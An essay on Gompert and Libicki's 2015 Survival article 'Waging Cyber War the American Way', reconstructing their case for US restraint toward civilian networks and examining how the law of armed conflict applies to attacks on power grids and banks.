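# Gompert and Libicki's "Waging Cyber War the American Way"

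## The article, its authors and the question it answers

Gompert and Libicki (2015) published "Waging Cyber War the American Way" in the August–September 2015 issue (volume 57, number 4) of *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. They ask how the United States can wage cyber war while keeping to its values and the law, and they argue for restraint toward civilian targets.

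Cyber war means one state's use of cyber attacks against another, either as part of an armed conflict or in place of one. In an interview with The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news outlet, Libicki defined it more loosely as the systematic use of operations in cyberspace, notably cyber attack, for political advantage. His definition would include much that falls short of war.

David C. Gompert came to cyber war from government. He trained as an engineer at the US Naval Academy, worked as a special assistant to Henry Kissinger and to President George H. W. Bush, and later ran the European arm of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. In 2009 and 2010 he was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, the second-ranking post in American intelligence. Martin Libicki is an analyst. By 2014 he was a senior scientist at RAND and a visiting professor at the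 Naval Academy, where Gompert also taught. That spring Libicki published *Why Cyber War Will Not and Should Not Have Its Grand Strategist* (2014), whose title suggests he had little patience with large claims for cyber weapons. The two men had been exchanging ideas for some time. In *The Paradox of Power* (2011), a book on American and Chinese vulnerability, Gompert and Saunders thanked Libicki for access to his "fertile mind".

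### What counts as an attack, and on what

A cyber attack disrupts, corrupts or destroys computer systems or the things they control. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program until its discovery in 2010. Cyber espionage means breaking in to copy information while leaving everything running, as Chinese hackers did when they took millions of records from the US government's personnel office. In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on offensive cyber operations, Lin and Zegart (2018) distinguish the two by their effect on information. Espionage, which they call exploitation, breaches its confidentiality, while an attack degrades its integrity or availability.

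Spies and saboteurs mostly get into a network by the same techniques, so a victim who finds an intruder cannot be sure which kind it is. An attacker also often has to enter the target well beforehand, for instance to install a hidden back door through which to deliver the weapon later. This is called pre-positioning, and to the victim it looks just like spying. A single operation can also combine spying and sabotage, as when North Korea broke into Sony Pictures in November 2014, disabled thousands of computers and stole unreleased films. Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual* points out that much of what people casually call a cyber attack is not necessarily an "attack" in the legal sense.

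The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how states may fight. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. A state at war may crash the network that guides the enemy's air defense missiles, but not a civilian hospital's patient records system. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks even on lawful targets if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. For example, a commander could not cut off emergency calls for a million people to silence one minor supply depot.

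Those examples are easy because the military and civilian sides can be separated. A dual-use target serves both. Long (2017), writing on how planners might choose strategic cyber targets, gives as examples commercial power plants and civilian communications, which some states rely on heavily to run their air defenses. Such cases are common in cyber war because, as Gompert and Saunders observe, military and civilian networks run largely on shared infrastructure.

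### The phrase "American way"

In the 2015 thesis *Cyber and the American Way of War*, Nemeth, a US Air Force officer, dates the concept of an American way of war to 1973, when the historian Russell Weigley published a book under that name. Weigley argued that American strategists had come to seek the outright destruction of the enemy's armed power, and later writers have likewise used the phrase to describe national habits.

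On that reading, the article's title would mean that it predicts how Americans will fight with computers from how they have fought before. Gompert and Saunders wrote that from the Civil War through two World Wars to Vietnam and Iraq, the United States had waged war in ways that affected civilians, while insisting that industry and infrastructure were legitimate targets because they enable the enemy's war effort. Anyone predicting from that record would expect the United States to launch cyber attacks on power grids rather than show restraint.

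So the title makes better sense as a prescription, with the "American way" meaning conduct that fits the values Americans profess. But if restraint is more an American ideal than an American practice, an appeal to national character is not enough to support the argument, which must also rest on legal requirements or American interests.

### American policy in 2015

Two official documents show where policy stood when the article came out. Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), a top-secret order on cyber operations, in October 2012. The privacy group EPIC (2013) immediately requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the National Security Agency refused. The *Guardian* published it in June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked it.

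The White House directive *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* separates "cyber collection", which is espionage, from operations meant to produce "cyber effects", which range from manipulating data to destroying equipment. Effects operations are defensive if they respond to an imminent threat or an ongoing attack. Offensive operations are any others the government conducts to produce effects outside its own networks. The White House said offensive operations could advance American objectives "with little or no warning to the adversary", with results ranging from subtle to severely damaging. It therefore ordered agencies to identify potential targets of national importance where a cyber attack would offer a better balance of effectiveness and risk than other instruments of power. It also warned that building the access and tools for a given target could take considerable time, which is a reason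 to start before a war begins.

The directive committed the government to its obligations under international law, including on sovereignty and neutrality, and "as applicable" to the law of armed conflict. Much of the practical control came from its approval rules. The President had to specifically approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which covered loss of life, significant damage to property, retaliation against the United States, serious foreign policy trouble and serious economic impact on the United States. Economic harm to the other country's civilians did not count by itself. A separate rule partly closed this gap by requiring agencies to get the consent of any country where they expected effects, unless the President had approved a military action that dispensed with consent or had granted an exception. Defensive operations had a further exemption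 for self-defense. Since an enemy would not consent, an offensive operation on its territory required a presidential decision of some kind. Donald Trump rescinded the directive in 2018, as CyberScoop reported in *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*.

The second document, a cyber strategy that the Department of Defense (2015) issued in April 2015, was public from the start. It gave the armed forces three missions: defending their own networks, defending the country against cyber attacks of significant consequence, and, if the President or the Secretary of Defense so directed, providing cyber capabilities to support military operations. The third mission is the offensive one, and the Department's examples included using cyber operations to end a conflict on American terms or to disrupt an adversary's military systems before the adversary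 could use force. Lin (2015), in *Two Observations About The New DOD Cyber Strategy*, called the strategy notable for its relative openness about such options. Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, was just as open when he launched it in a speech at Stanford.

In the same strategy, the Department promised that American cyber operations would always follow "a doctrine of restraint", to the extent needed to save lives and keep property from being destroyed. It also promised to follow the law of armed conflict and to act in line with American values, including the rule of law, privacy and the free flow of information. In June it published a new manual on the law of war with a chapter on cyber operations. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015) cites a 2011 report to Congress, according to which the tenets of that law apply in cyberspace, although the domain's "unique aspects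 may require clarification".

The promise ruled out less than it seems to. Farrell and Glaser (2018), two political scientists, quote a passage in the strategy that lists "military-related critical infrastructure" among the things American forces should be able to disrupt. A power grid that supplies both radar stations and homes could fit that description. A commentary in Good Authority pointed out that the strategy also left out American spying and covert operations such as Stuxnet, although both are central to what the United States can do in this field. By the summer of 2015, the government had publicly committed itself to law and restraint in general terms, but it had left open which shared systems it would spare in a war.

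### Two forerunners

Gompert had already proposed an answer for one rival, China. In 2011, he and Saunders argued that the United States and China could each gravely harm the other through computer networks, and that neither could protect itself by defense alone. Lines of code are a crude measure, but the two noted that defensive software had between 5 and 10 million, while the average piece of malware had 170. They granted that networks usually recover within days or weeks and that defenders learn from attacks. But a short, total failure of air traffic control could disrupt an economy long after service resumed. They therefore relied on deterrence through fear of retaliation, and also wanted an explicit agreement in which each country would pledge not to be the first to attack networks critical to the other's well-being, such as those behind banking, utilities and transport. They called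 these networks "strategic cyberspace" and coupled the pledge with similar ones on nuclear weapons and satellites.

The pledge did not cover espionage or noncritical networks. It also did not cover military networks once fighting had begun, because Gompert and Saunders thought neither side's armed forces would ever give those up as targets. But if military and civilian traffic share the same equipment, an attack on military networks can spill into civilian ones, and the victim may respond in kind. They therefore looked for what Cold War strategists called a firebreak, a recognizable gap between limited and general war.

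Gompert and Libicki rejected a ban on all military cyber attacks that might bring down civilian networks. They thought it unrealistic because norms against harming civilians "tend to be ignored" when they get in the way of victory. They preferred to control who could authorize an attack. Commanders could attack a network that served only enemy forces and had no link to others, but political leaders would have to order any attack that had a real chance of affecting civilians. Better intelligence would also help, because a well-aimed virus might disable only the military network on a shared server, while a bomb would take out every network the server supports.

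This restraint is narrower than it first appears. Gompert and Saunders would have put critical civilian networks off limits at all times "except in retaliation", and the bargain relies on the threat to strike those networks in return. Yet they also wanted the United States to declare that the laws of war on harm to civilians apply in cyberspace. A threat against the networks a population depends on is hard to reconcile with a duty to spare that population.

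In *Sino-American Strategic Restraint in an Age of Vulnerability* (2012), a short paper drawn from the book, Gompert and Saunders warned that China's army might see the pledges on satellites and networks as giving up its best chance to avoid defeat, because American forces depend so heavily on both. They also saw a risk that China, relieved of the fear of escalation, would feel freer to use conventional force in East Asia. They hoped China's civilian leaders would support restraint as they came to see how exposed their own economy was.

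The second forerunner, Gompert and Libicki's *Cyber warfare and Sino-American crisis instability* (2014), also in *Survival*, addresses the part of the problem that the pledge left out. It starts from the standoff between Chinese and American conventional forces in the western Pacific. Each side aims its forces at the other's and could damage them within days or hours, so whoever strikes first gains an important advantage. Under these conditions, which strategists call crisis instability, an incident over Taiwan or in the South China Sea could set off a war that neither government wants. Gompert and Libicki asked whether cyber warfare makes one or both sides even more inclined to strike first. They complained that defense analysts had neglected the question, partly because those analysts underrated the role of cyber attacks in preparing the battlefield.

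There is good reason to suspect that it does. The 2011 book had already noted the incentive to disable the enemy's command networks before the enemy disables one's own, and the proposed pledge left those networks open to attack in wartime. Gompert and Saunders had offered a partial remedy, a reciprocal promise not to wage cyber war until hostilities had begun. Such a promise would be hardest to keep for the side that expected to gain the most by breaking it.

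## Gompert and Libicki's case for restraint

The text of the 2015 article was not available, so this section reconstructs the case for restraint from Gompert and Libicki's earlier and later writing, both joint and separate, and credits each argument to its source. Gompert favored restraint because he feared what attacks on civilian networks would do to both countries, while Libicki favored it because he doubted that such attacks would gain anything. These premises are nearly opposites, and the kind of restraint that makes sense depends on which is right.

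### Military targets

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a monograph for the US Air Force, Libicki (2009) distinguished operational cyber war, which supports forces in combat by attacking the enemy's military systems, from strategic cyber war, which attacks the enemy's society. He thought operational cyber war had a useful niche but strategic cyber war was unlikely to be decisive. Nuclear strategists make much the same distinction between counterforce attacks, on military capabilities, and countervalue attacks, on what a society values, such as its economy.

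Libicki's reasons come from how cyber weapons work. An attacker usually gets in through a flaw in the target system. After an attack, the defenders know to look for the flaw and can often close it, so the same method works less well the second time. Libicki wrote that attacks in cyberspace "deplete themselves quickly". Their damage is also hard to predict and to measure afterwards. These limits are a serious handicap for a government that wants to coerce another by hurting its population, because coercion depends on a believable threat of more pain. Unlike bombers, which can return to a city every night, a hacker may not be able to get back into the same power company.

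The short duration of the damage matters much less on a battlefield. Help Net Security's *U.S. should focus on the protection of critical networks against cyber attacks*, a news report on the monograph, gives the example of disabling a surface-to-air missile system that protects an important target. The system needs to stay disabled only while aircraft pass.

Libicki discussed the military uses in more detail in his book *Cyberspace in Peace and War*, from which the U.S. Naval Institute published an excerpt in 2016. Suppose a commander planning a kinetic attack (one using physical force, such as bombs or missiles) worries about the counterattack. Hackers who confuse the enemy's command system, or just delay its orders, could give the operation time to succeed with fewer casualties. Bombing the command system may be impossible because its key parts are buried or hidden inside a larger center,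 or because the air defenses are too strong for aircraft to stay and search. Libicki argued that a low chance of success by hacking may then be better than none. Once a country has the hackers and the intelligence, most attacks also require only the hackers' time and put none of them in danger.

Timing is the main difficulty. Cyberattacks work best early, because defenders tighten their systems as fighting continues, but preparing one often takes months. Commanders may have to hold off bombing the target in the meantime, and some will reasonably prefer to destroy it. Libicki suggested preparing attacks on many targets in case planners choose one of them, though he admitted that no country has unlimited hackers.

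None of these uses requires a civilian target, but the same excerpt suggests why hackers might choose one. Cyber units have to persuade commanders used to physical force that they have something to offer. One way would be a visible strategic campaign, which they could run without coordinating with combat units. Libicki doubted that such a campaign would even impress commanders, because they might assume that civilian systems are easier to attack than air defenses and so learn little from it. This argument for restraint is more practical than an appeal to American values because it addresses what cyber units might want.

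Libicki considered collateral damage one of the real drawbacks of a cyber attack. He was less patient with legal worries, calling the fear of violating the law of armed conflict "not-always-well-founded" and remarking that lawyers love to chew over cyber attacks. That passage is hard to reconcile with a reading of him as a humanitarian. He seems to have thought that American commanders were, if anything, too nervous about the law.

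### Why spare the enemy's society?

Gompert's case for restraint began with the damage that attacks on satellites and computer networks would do. In *The Future of Sino-American Relations*, a National Interest article drawn from their 2011 book, he and Saunders wrote that such attacks would be "devastating" to both the American and the Chinese economies, but also inexpensive and "virtually nonviolent" compared with strategic bombing. On this view, the lack of bloodshed makes restraint more necessary, because a leader who would never bomb a city might disable its banks in a crisis.

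Libicki distrusted talk of this kind. His 2014 essay on grand strategists opens with enthusiasts who want cyber war to have its own Billy Mitchell or Giulio Douhet, the American and Italian advocates of air power. Douhet had argued that bombing cities would break a nation's will to fight. Libicki thought that a classic work on cyber war would probably do harm. Such a work could, for example, persuade governments that they could win wars easily by switching off the other side's economy.

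The two premises support different kinds of restraint. If Gompert is right, sparing civilian networks means giving up a powerful weapon, which makes sense mainly if the rival gives it up too. That is why he wanted a pledge from China. If Libicki is right, the United States gives up very little by sparing those networks and can do so whatever China does.

Later events gave each of them some support. *Survival* published their article in the summer of 2015, a few months before the first cyber attack known to have caused a blackout. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, found only two public cases in which a cyber attack had turned off the power to hundreds of thousands of people. Both were in Ukraine, in 2015 and 2016, and both took long preparation inside the networks. Two cases are little evidence for enthusiasts'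 comparison of cyber weapons to the bomber. But the study also cites reports that NotPetya, a Russian operation, did more than $10 billion in damage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that attacks on an economy achieve little. Libicki's argument, though, was about winning, and the record includes no case in which such damage made a government give in.

### Who gives the order

In their National Interest piece, Gompert and Libicki accept attacks on military networks in wartime, but argue that political leaders must tightly control such "tactical cyber war" to avoid escalation. Gompert, who had run part of the intelligence system, evidently did not want mid-ranking officers deciding whether to risk a wider war.

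In the excerpt from the U.S. Naval Institute, Libicki instead argued that standard operating procedures are a poor guide in cyber war, because nobody can say in advance which means of attack will suit a given class of target, let alone predict the effects. He concluded that commanders must have the power to depart from procedure when a crisis calls for it. A cautious politician could argue from the same uncertainty that nobody below the cabinet should take the chance.

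The two positions fit together if politicians decide which systems to attack and commanders decide how. This is close to the arrangement described earlier, in which commanders may attack a network that serves only enemy forces, but political leaders decide on anything with a real chance of affecting civilians. It works only if someone can tell the two kinds of network apart beforehand. According to Help Net Security, Libicki's monograph found that it is rarely clear what an attack can damage, deliberately or collaterally. A commander could in good faith classify a network as purely military and then discover that a hospital depended on it. The rule would work better if it treated any network of uncertain reach as shared with civilians, although that would send many more decisions to Washington during a fast-moving war.

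### Short of war

Outside armed conflict, Libicki thought the main effort should go into defense. According to RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), the press release for his monograph, threats to punish attackers will do little to protect the networks behind electric power, telephone service, banking and military command. To punish an attacker, a government must first know who it is, and in cyberspace it may be doing little more than guessing. It must also be able to stop the punishment when the attacker stops, but a victim that cannot identify the attacker can hardly tell when the attacks have ended, and so cannot reward good behavior.

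RAND's release therefore puts diplomacy, economic measures and prosecution ahead of retaliation. Libicki did not rule out a kinetic response, but he warned, in a passage quoted by Farrell and Glaser, that it would swap the limited risks of escalation in cyberspace for the "nearly unlimited risk of violent escalation". He still held a version of this view in his 2017 testimony to Congress, titled *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture*.

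If threats of punishment hardly work in cyberspace, Gompert's own pledge has a weak basis, because it depends on deterrence. He and Saunders wrote that confidence in the pledges "ultimately rests on the bedrock of mutual deterrence".

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the two were thinking of different attacks. Libicki's doubts apply to anonymous intrusions in peacetime, when the culprit might be a government, a criminal gang or a student. Gompert was thinking of a crippling attack on American banks or power grids during a confrontation with China. Washington would have little trouble guessing who was behind such an attack, and the attack would have little point if China hid its involvement. So deterrence may well work against the largest attacks but fail against everyday ones, which Gompert's pledge did not cover.

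Gompert and Saunders called arms control in cyberspace "absurd", and Libicki similarly concluded in his monograph that cyber weapons were too amorphous for traditional treaties. Inspectors can count missiles in silos but have no comparable way to count undiscovered software flaws, so any restraint has to last without verification.

### How the adversary fights

China is the adversary in nearly all of this writing. Gompert and Saunders thought its military focused on cyber and antisatellite attacks because these could neutralize American advantages in conventional forces. The attacks they described target the networks that American ships and aircraft use to communicate. These are counterforce attacks, the kind Libicki recommended to American commanders. Gompert and Saunders thought China was vulnerable too, because it increasingly relied on satellites and networks.

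*On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare*, a study of the Chinese defense journal *Guofang Keji*, takes up the Western debate over whether cyber war is a weapon of the weak or multiplies the advantages of the strong. Gompert's pledge left military networks open to attack, which is valuable to the United States if cyber war favors the strong but mostly benefits China if it favors the weak.

Another remedy needs no Chinese cooperation. *How cyberattacks can stymie the US efforts to defend Taiwan*, an extract in the Indian defense magazine FORCE, assumes that armed forces tend to use weapons that are effective, affordable and not heinous. It points out that the Pentagon can design its own networks as it likes, and so could remove the weaknesses that tempt an enemy to attack. A more resilient American network would make a Chinese first strike less rewarding.

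### Principle and interest

The reasons for restraint fail under different conditions. Fear of retaliation applies only against an enemy that can retaliate, so it is a strong reason in a war with China and hardly a reason at all against a small state with few hackers. Fear of escalation applies only while the war can still get worse, and loses most of its force once the enemy has brought down the American power grid. Libicki's doubts about whether cyberattacks work apply to enemies of any size, but a weapon that defenders could not easily shut out would remove them. Those doubts also give a commander no reason to forgo an attack that would be useful.

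The restraints of values and law do not depend on the enemy's strength. Even if self-interest gave the United States no reason for restraint, the rule of distinction would still protect purely civilian networks, and proportionality would limit the harm from attacks on military ones. These rules offer less protection when a target is dual-use. Lawyers may well accept an attack on a power grid that also powers the enemy's radar. In a war with China, self-interest would then protect civilians better than law, because the United States would have good reason to leave the grid alone even if its lawyers approved the attack.

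So self-interest could provide most of the case for restraint against a strong rival. But the United States has mostly fought weak rivals since the end of the Cold War, and against them the case would have to rest mainly on principle, with some support from Libicki's skepticism.

### The problem of access

Gompert and Libicki's 2014 article was about escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* examines one way an intrusion could turn a crisis into a war. A state expects an attack during a crisis, so it searches its networks harder than usual and is more likely to find an intruder who may have been there for years. The intruder may be spying or pre-positioning for an attack, and cannot credibly say which. The state could decide it is safer to use force first.

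Evidence that states behave this way is scarce. The study acknowledges that observational data, surveys and simulations show little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, perhaps because most of these attacks do too little damage to be worth a war. But there had been no military crisis between great powers in the previous two decades, and the simulations mostly used American participants. The study therefore turned to official documents and military writings. American policy recognized that an adversary might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Chinese writers recognized that an attack is hard to tell apart from the preparation for one, but did not discuss the resulting danger of escalation. The two governments also had no crisis hotline for cyberspace. The study concludes that the risk "cannot be dismissed", which seems fair given such limited evidence.

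This problem worries analysts most when it involves nuclear weapons, because a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis may fear losing the ability to retaliate. Gompert and Libicki published another article in *Survival* in 2019, on cyber war and "nuclear peace".

According to the study, an intruder in a power grid's control systems is more likely to be preparing an attack than gathering intelligence, since such systems hold few secrets worth stealing. This is a problem for Gompert's pledge on civilian networks. To convince China of its restraint, the United States would have to keep its hackers out of Chinese grids in peacetime. Yet the pledge relies on the threat to retaliate against those same grids, and such an attack can take months or years to prepare from inside. Staying out would make retaliation slow and uncertain, but if Chinese defenders found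 American hackers inside, the pledge would look like a trick.

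## What the law of armed conflict requires of cyber attacks

The Obama administration had promised that American cyber operations would follow the law of armed conflict. How much that promise restrained them depends on what the law requires, which the Department of Defense called "not well-settled" in the cyber chapter of its June 2015 *Law of War Manual*.

### The Pentagon's reading

The chapter judges a cyber attack by its results, so code that does the kind of physical damage a bomb would do is subject to the same rules as a bomb. American forces therefore could not destroy the computers of a stock exchange, a bank or a university unless those computers met the test for a military objective. They also could not use a virus written to spread and destroy uncontrollably through civilian networks.

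The law gives much less protection against operations below that level. The Department says that defacing a government web page, spreading propaganda, and briefly interrupting communications or internet service generally would not count as "attacks" in the legal sense. An operation is also less likely to count as an attack if its effects are temporary or reversible. Operations that are not attacks need not aim at a military objective, and commanders may direct them at civilians if they are militarily necessary and cause no needless inconvenience.

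Even when an operation counts as an attack, the Department takes a narrow view of which harms proportionality covers. Planners must weigh deaths, injuries and damage to property. They can leave out remote harms, inconvenience and temporary losses, and generally also the money businesses lose when they cannot trade online. Much of what Gompert feared from attacks on banks and utilities would fall into the categories they can leave out.

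The chapter leaves a large gap between brief disruptions and destructive attacks. The Department does not make clear which rules govern a blackout that lasts two weeks but breaks nothing.

### When nothing breaks

In *Wired warfare 3.0*, Michael Schmitt (2019), a law professor and retired Air Force colonel, traces the uncertainty to two disputed words. The first is "attack". The ban on targeting civilian property, the rule of proportionality and most of the duty to take precautions apply only to attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

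Schmitt was general editor of the *Tallinn Manual*, in which experts convened by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The manual was published in 2013 and expanded in 2017, and it binds no government. The experts agreed that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most also counted an operation that disables a system so that it needs new physical parts. Some would include one that forces the owners to reinstall software, and others one that stops a system from working as designed in any way. Most thought that cutting off all e-mail in a country would not be an attack.

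On the narrowest reading of "attack", hackers could legally block a civilian broadcaster's transmissions to weaken support for the war, because doing so breaks nothing. On the broadest, this would be an illegal attack on a civilian object. Foreseeable indirect harm counts on either reading. Schmitt (2022), in *International humanitarian law and the conduct of cyber hostilities*, gives the example of shutting down a power grid during a winter storm, when people could die without heating.

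In *Twenty years on*, Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann (2020), writing as lawyers for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization most closely associated with the law of armed conflict, argued that states may not set out solely to disrupt civilians' internet service, even if the disruption does not legally count as an attack. Schmitt doubts that states will accept this soon, because it would rule out too many operations.

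### Whether data is an object

The other disputed word is "object". The law protects civilian objects, but most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is not an object, because nobody can see or touch it. On that view, deleting an enemy's tax records or bank balances would not count as an attack if no machine broke and nobody got hurt. A minority would have protected data essential to civilian life.

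Schmitt asks why an archive of paper documents should have protection that its electronic equivalent lacks. But he also thinks protecting all data would forbid too much, because armies have long tried to influence enemy populations, and doing so online can mean altering or deleting data on a civilian website. France has tried a compromise that treats content, such as records, as an object. When an operation interferes with the data that makes a system run, France judges it by its effect on the system. Schmitt likes the result but has trouble finding a legal basis for it.

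His own solution is a policy under which states would promise not to interfere with "essential civilian functions or services", whatever they thought the law allowed. They would also give up any operation whose expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with its expected benefit. He had earlier suggested that states could start treating such operations as attacks, but he now calls that proposal misguided. His new proposal resembles Gompert's pledge on banking, utilities and transport.

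### Where states stand

By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sorted what they found:

| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Undecided or silent on the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an operation be an attack without physical damage? (24 states) | 6 | 12 | 6 |
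| Is data an object? (11 states) | 2 | 7 | 2 |

More governments have adopted broad readings than narrow ones, but most have taken no position, so the counts are weak evidence of what customary law requires. The counts also depend on who classifies the statements. New Zealand's statement covers "loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic class it as narrow, while Schmitt and *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO center in Tallinn, class it as broad.

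American allies disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack. Israel requires physical damage, while Britain requires effects like those of a conventional attack. France counts an operation that stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily, if the enemy has to act to restore it. British and French officers planning the same operation could therefore disagree about whether the targeting rules applied.

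According to the law professor Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), Ukraine has recently endorsed roughly the Tallinn majority's view that a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical harm or a loss of function that requires new parts. Ukraine's experience of Russian hacking might have led it to support the broad reading instead. Liivoja considers a new treaty unrealistic for now, so any change will have to come through statements like Ukraine's. Schmitt expects the narrow reading to lose ground as societies come to depend more on their networks. That is plausible, but a state at war may value its freedom to attack more than the protection a broad reading would give it.

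### A grid that serves radars and hospitals

Suppose American hackers can shut down a regional power grid that supplies both an enemy's air-defense network and several hospitals. Their lawyers would first ask whether the shutdown is an attack. If the malware wrecks generators, everyone would agree that it is. If the malware only opens circuit breakers that the operators can close again, the shutdown may still be an attack, because patients could foreseeably die. But if the hospitals' backup generators can easily outlast a two-hour outage, there may be no attack on the narrow reading of the term, and the commander would have only looser duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians.

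If the operation is an attack, the principle of distinction requires that it be directed at a military objective. Such an objective must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and disabling it must offer a definite military advantage. A grid that powers radars can meet that test even if nearly all its customers are civilians. Schmitt describes the prevailing view that any military use, however slight, makes the whole object a lawful target, except for parts that are easy to separate. So if the hackers can reach the one substation that feeds the radars, they should not black out the region. The hospitals' own computers are off limits in any case, because a separate rule protects medical services from interference.

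The rule of proportionality would probably permit an attacker to cut power for half an hour while aircraft pass, but not for a week in January to gain the same half hour of advantage. It is harder to decide which consequences count. Dunlap (2011), a retired major general who had been the Air Force's second-ranking lawyer, argues in *Perspectives for Cyber Strategists on Law for Cyberwar* that the law covers only harm that the attack foreseeably and directly causes. He thinks it may be wise to consider second- and third-order effects, but not legally necessary. The Pentagon similarly excludes "remote harms". It is unclear whether a death on the third day, when a hospital's generator runs out of fuel, would be remote, but a planner who knows where the hospitals are could hardly call it unforeseeable. Deaths in traffic accidents after the signals fail would be easier to exclude.

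The duty to take precautions applies even if the attack passes these tests. The attacker must verify the target, choose the means and the target that will do civilians the least harm for a similar advantage, and give a warning if circumstances permit. The obvious alternative here is to hack the air-defense network instead of the grid. Schmitt says the law requires a commander to take such an option if it sacrifices no military advantage. The Department of Defense says only that cyber tools may be preferable to bombs "as a matter of policy", and that planners may also consider that a tool might work only once. Schmitt also accepts that reason for withholding a cyber tool, so the duty has a sizable exception.

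Other precautions are poorly suited to cyber attacks. A warning would give the defenders time to disconnect the system, and nobody can call back an attack that takes effect almost instantly. The defender also has a duty to keep military and civilian systems apart where feasible, but few countries are likely to build a second power grid for their radars.

The law would require the Americans to cut off as little of the grid as the mission allowed, but it would not bar them from attacking it. Gompert and Libicki's pledge to spare such networks except in retaliation went further than the law.

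### A bank network

A bank is a harder case because attacking it might kill almost nobody. Long's *A cyber SIOP*, named after the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war, sorts cyber targets into counterforce and countervalue, as nuclear planners did, and counts financial systems as countervalue. Long points out that cyber weapons make it possible to do great harm to a society by attacking its banks and capital markets, with very few civilian deaths, but he expects an attack on electrical power to cause deaths indirectly.

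Suppose hackers freeze payments at an enemy's largest commercial banks for ten days. If the banks have no military role, they are civilian objects, and the broad reading of "attack" prohibits the freeze. On the narrow reading, the freeze is not an attack because nothing has broken. If the hackers instead scramble the ledgers, so that nobody can prove what is in an account, whether the law prohibits the operation may depend on whether data is an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not.

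The Pentagon's lawyers would still object unless the operation was militarily necessary. If it destroyed enemy property, the necessities of war would also have to demand it "imperatively". But the Department of Defense has not settled when interfering with a computer system counts as destroying property.

American doctrine could also allow open attacks on banks. The United States is one of the few states that treat "war-sustaining" objects, such as the oil exports that pay for an army, as military objectives. A bank that handles the oil money might qualify. Proportionality would do little to protect it, since lost business generally does not count as civilian harm. The attack is easier to justify because it sheds no blood, even if many people lose access to their savings.

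The main protection for banks would therefore be policy. In 2010 General Keith Alexander, the first head of US Cyber Command, told Congress that he could hardly imagine attacking a bank unless the enemy used it solely for military operations. Dunlap thought this might be sensible policy but pointed out that no legal rule contains the word "solely". Schmitt expects the United States to retreat from its position on war-sustaining objects because its own financial system is so exposed to cyber attack.

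### Are these the right rules?

Some critics think these rules are the wrong starting point. In *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2012 Hoover Institution paper, Rabkin and Rabkin trace civilian immunity to a bargain made in land wars. Invading armies had to deal with the local population, so they promised not to harm people who stayed out of the fighting. But at sea, navies could lawfully seize enemy merchant ships and their cargo, as long as they treated the crews decently.

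The Rabkins think cyber conflict is more like older naval warfare. Hackers seize no territory, rarely meet the enemy's civilians and can do economic damage without killing anyone. They argue that rules meant to keep civilians from dying in crossfire make less sense when the harm is something like a failed credit card payment. They would keep humanitarian limits where lives are at stake, including protection for hospitals, but let the United States answer foreign cyber attacks by disrupting finance or transport for hours or days.

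They also argue that military networks may be the more dangerous targets. An officer who suddenly loses contact with superiors may overreact, and commanders with nuclear weapons may decide to use them before losing control of them. This argument is a problem for Gompert and Libicki, who preferred military targets but also worried about crisis instability. The law does not resolve the problem, because the rule of distinction is meant to protect civilians, not to prevent escalation. But a government could accept the argument and still spare the banks if it also avoided attacking nuclear command networks.

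The naval analogy is weaker. Seizing a merchant ship hurts its owners, but the ICRC has warned, in a passage Schmitt quotes, that tampering with certain data could halt public services and private businesses. That could harm civilians more than physical destruction would. Commerce raiders could also board a ship, check its nationality and see to the crew's safety. By the Rabkins' own account, the system broke down in the twentieth century, when submarines and aircraft could not do this and began to sink ships without warning. Hackers have much the same problem, because they often cannot tell who depends on a network, especially if the defender has hidden its layout.

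The Rabkins would even consider licensing civilian hackers, as governments once licensed private raiders. Civilian hackers are already active in several wars, and Rodenhäuser (2026), in *Civilian hackers in war*, holds that the law of armed conflict limits them too.

Dunlap thinks the basic rules of the law of armed conflict are sufficient for cyber war and that the difficulty usually lies in establishing the facts. He worries about adding new rules because a norm, once established, "forever after can be a legal impediment", and the country with the most advanced cyber weapons would give up the most. Rivals might also have other aims for an agreement. Russia, for example, regarded "ideological aggression" as a central evil of cyber war, and a treaty on those terms could help governments censor the internet.

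Schmitt replies that ambiguity also leaves the enemy free. If American lawyers leave open whether a ten-day payment freeze is an attack, Chinese lawyers can use the same ambiguity to justify an operation against banks in New York. A government can adopt his proposal on essential services without conceding any legal duty, but Schmitt hopes the policy will eventually become binding law, which is what Dunlap feared. Washington could resist this by saying each time that it was acting by choice, because customary law forms only when states believe the law obliges them to act as they do. Its rivals would then have less reason to rely on American restraint, since Washington could abandon it at any time.

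## Whether restraint is wise against rivals who fight differently

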